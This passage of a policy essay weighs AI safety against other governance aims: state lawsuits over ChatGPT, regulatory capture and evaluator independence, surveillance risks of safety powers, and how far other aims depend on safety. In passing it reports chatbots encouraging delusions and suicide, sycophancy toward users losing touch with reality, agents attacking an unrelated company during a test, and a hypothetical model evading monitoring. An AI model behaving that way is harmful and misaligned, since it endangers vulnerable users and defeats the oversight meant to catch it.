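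Laws on frontier AI have since given this objection more force. California's SB 53 counts deaths as catastrophic only if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If a chatbot contributed to 500 suicides, one at a time, none would count toward that threshold. TechTarget argues that policymakers respond quickly to threats that resemble familiar security problems, citing the executive order that followed the alarm over Mythos Preview. They treat fairness, effects on work and concentration of power with much less urgency. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, who took part in the Delphi study, points out there that a perfectly secure model could still be the wrong tool for choosing whom to hire.

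Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

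These suits are also part of the reply, because attention to catastrophic risk did not prevent action on present harms. State prosecutors pursued those harms in the same autumn that extinction was in the headlines, and California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack a month later. Still, nobody knows how much sooner the states would have acted if catastrophe had taken up less of the debate.

Some present harms have the same cause as the severe ones. A model that learns to please people may praise a student's weak argument, and it may also agree with a user who is losing touch with reality. Better training and monitoring could reduce both problems. Lawmakers could use this overlap by requiring developers to report repeated serious harm to individuals as well as single disasters. These measures would not help someone whom a hiring system rejects unfairly, so work on discrimination still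 needs its own staff and budget. Researchers could test whether work on catastrophic risk crowds out work on discrimination by comparing how many discrimination cases an agency pursues before and after it takes on catastrophic risk.

### Rules that suit the largest companies

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of concealing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thinks Clark and Amodei are sincere. Even if they are, they could still propose rules that happen to protect their company.

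Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) makes a good case that companies lobby for rules that suit them rather than for fewer rules. Companies spent much of the $5.3 billion that went into federal lobbying in 2025. Anthropic has agreed to admit embedded evaluators and wants governments to require the same of its competitors, which gives it an advantage only if they find the requirement harder to bear. The economist Bruce Yandle used the term "Bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people who support a regulation for profit and people who support it on principle, as both groups did with bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Il Foglio thinks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acts as both.

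Fixed costs could cause this even if everyone meant well. If complying with a safety law cost every developer $20 million a year, an invented figure, that would be 0.04 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 20 percent for one with $100 million.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that the evaluators may not be independent. It reports that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's safety claims, which suggests that these ties have not silenced it. But a billion-dollar contract gives an evaluator an obvious reason to be lenient. Paying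 evaluators from a public fund that all large developers contribute to would remove that reason.

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This is true, but an industry can thrive with only a few companies in it. Revenue thresholds answer the objection more directly. If a law applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as the main duties in SB 53 do, the smallest covered company in the example would pay at most 4 percent of its revenue. Regulators should then watch whether new companies still enter the market and whether growing ones stop just below the threshold.

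People who distrust Anthropic also disagree about policy. *The American Conservative* warns that regulation will stifle new companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts Amodei's power, but thinks that a few unrestrained companies racing for market share are likely to produce the worst outcomes. If the companies cannot be trusted to police themselves, someone else has to write the rules and pay the people who check compliance.

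### Safety powers in the wrong hands

Safeguards against misuse often depend on monitoring users. Anthropic's classifiers already scan conversations for help with biological weapons. A government could order a company to use similar software to find plans to protest or a journalist's sources. Hundreds of millions of people now discuss their work, health and politics with chatbots, so few surveillance systems would reveal more about them.

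A government with the power to stop a dangerous model could also use that power to punish the model's maker. In 2026 the American government restricted Anthropic through export controls and a supply chain designation, and a federal judge found that one designation was retaliation for criticism. Officials used laws written for other purposes. Powers designed for AI would give them more direct control, and the public might object less in an emergency. Safety restrictions can also leave a few officials with exclusive access to the best models, which is one of the conditions that could make an AI-enabled coup possible.

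The government already had the powers it used against Anthropic, so refusing to pass safety laws would not remove these dangers. A well-designed law could constrain officials more tightly by setting clear standards of evidence and requiring prompt court review. It could also limit the state's own use of AI. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei listed public safety and the balance of power between state and society as separate policy areas. Lawmakers should judge each power granted for safety by its effect on both.

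The objection applies much more to monitoring users than to testing models. Making a dozen companies test their models before release reveals almost nothing about ordinary people, whereas making them scan every conversation could reveal a great deal. Where scanning is necessary, a law could limit it to a short list of mass-casualty weapons and attacks, forbid police to use the results for anything else without a warrant, and require companies to publish how often officials ask for data. Those figures would show whether officials were using the power beyond its original purpose.

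### Three meanings of "integral"

People who call safety integral to AI governance may mean that it comes first, that it is one aim among several, or that the other aims depend on it. The difference matters when aims conflict. Suppose thousands of clinics use a model that shows signs of evading monitoring. An official who always puts safety first would shut it down. One who treats safety as one aim among several would weigh the danger against the harm of delaying patients' treatment. One who believes other aims depend on safety would ask whether the clinics could keep treating patients if the model misbehaved.

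Always putting safety first would require evidence that severe misuse and misalignment threaten so much more harm than anything else that no gain elsewhere could outweigh it. It would also require evidence that safety measures reduce that harm. The Delphi study supports neither point. Its experts rated the threat from concentrated power close to that from misuse, and they did not assess particular measures. Since some safety measures could concentrate power, always putting safety first might increase the total danger.

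It takes much less to show that safety is one aim among several. Severe harm has to be likely enough to matter, and some measures have to prevent more harm than they cause. The events of 2026 largely meet this standard. Agents attacked a company unconnected to their test, and OpenAI estimated that better monitoring would have raised the alarm before the breach. People who regard AI as a normal technology could accept that safety is integral in this sense, since they already favour incident reporting and better defences.

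To show that other aims depend on safety, researchers would need cases in which neglecting safety made another aim fail, and similar cases in which better safety prevented the failure. There is some evidence of the first kind. Hackers used commercial models to steal hundreds of millions of records from Mexican government agencies, so protecting citizens' privacy required preventing that misuse. Public bodies in Britain and the Netherlands took websites offline because of the PHP flaws. But even if safety policy worked perfectly, an employer could still use an obedient model to discriminate, and a company could still dominate a market.

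Safety policy also depends on other parts of governance. Companies that want to exchange warnings need antitrust agencies to allow it, and employees who report a dangerous test need employment law to protect them. The evidence supports the claim that some of governance's other aims, especially privacy and reliable public services, depend on preventing severe misuse, but it does not show that all of them do. Researchers could measure how much these aims depend on safety without waiting for a catastrophe, for instance by comparing public bodies that installed the PHP repair quickly with those that did not, and counting how many services failed and how many people lost their data.
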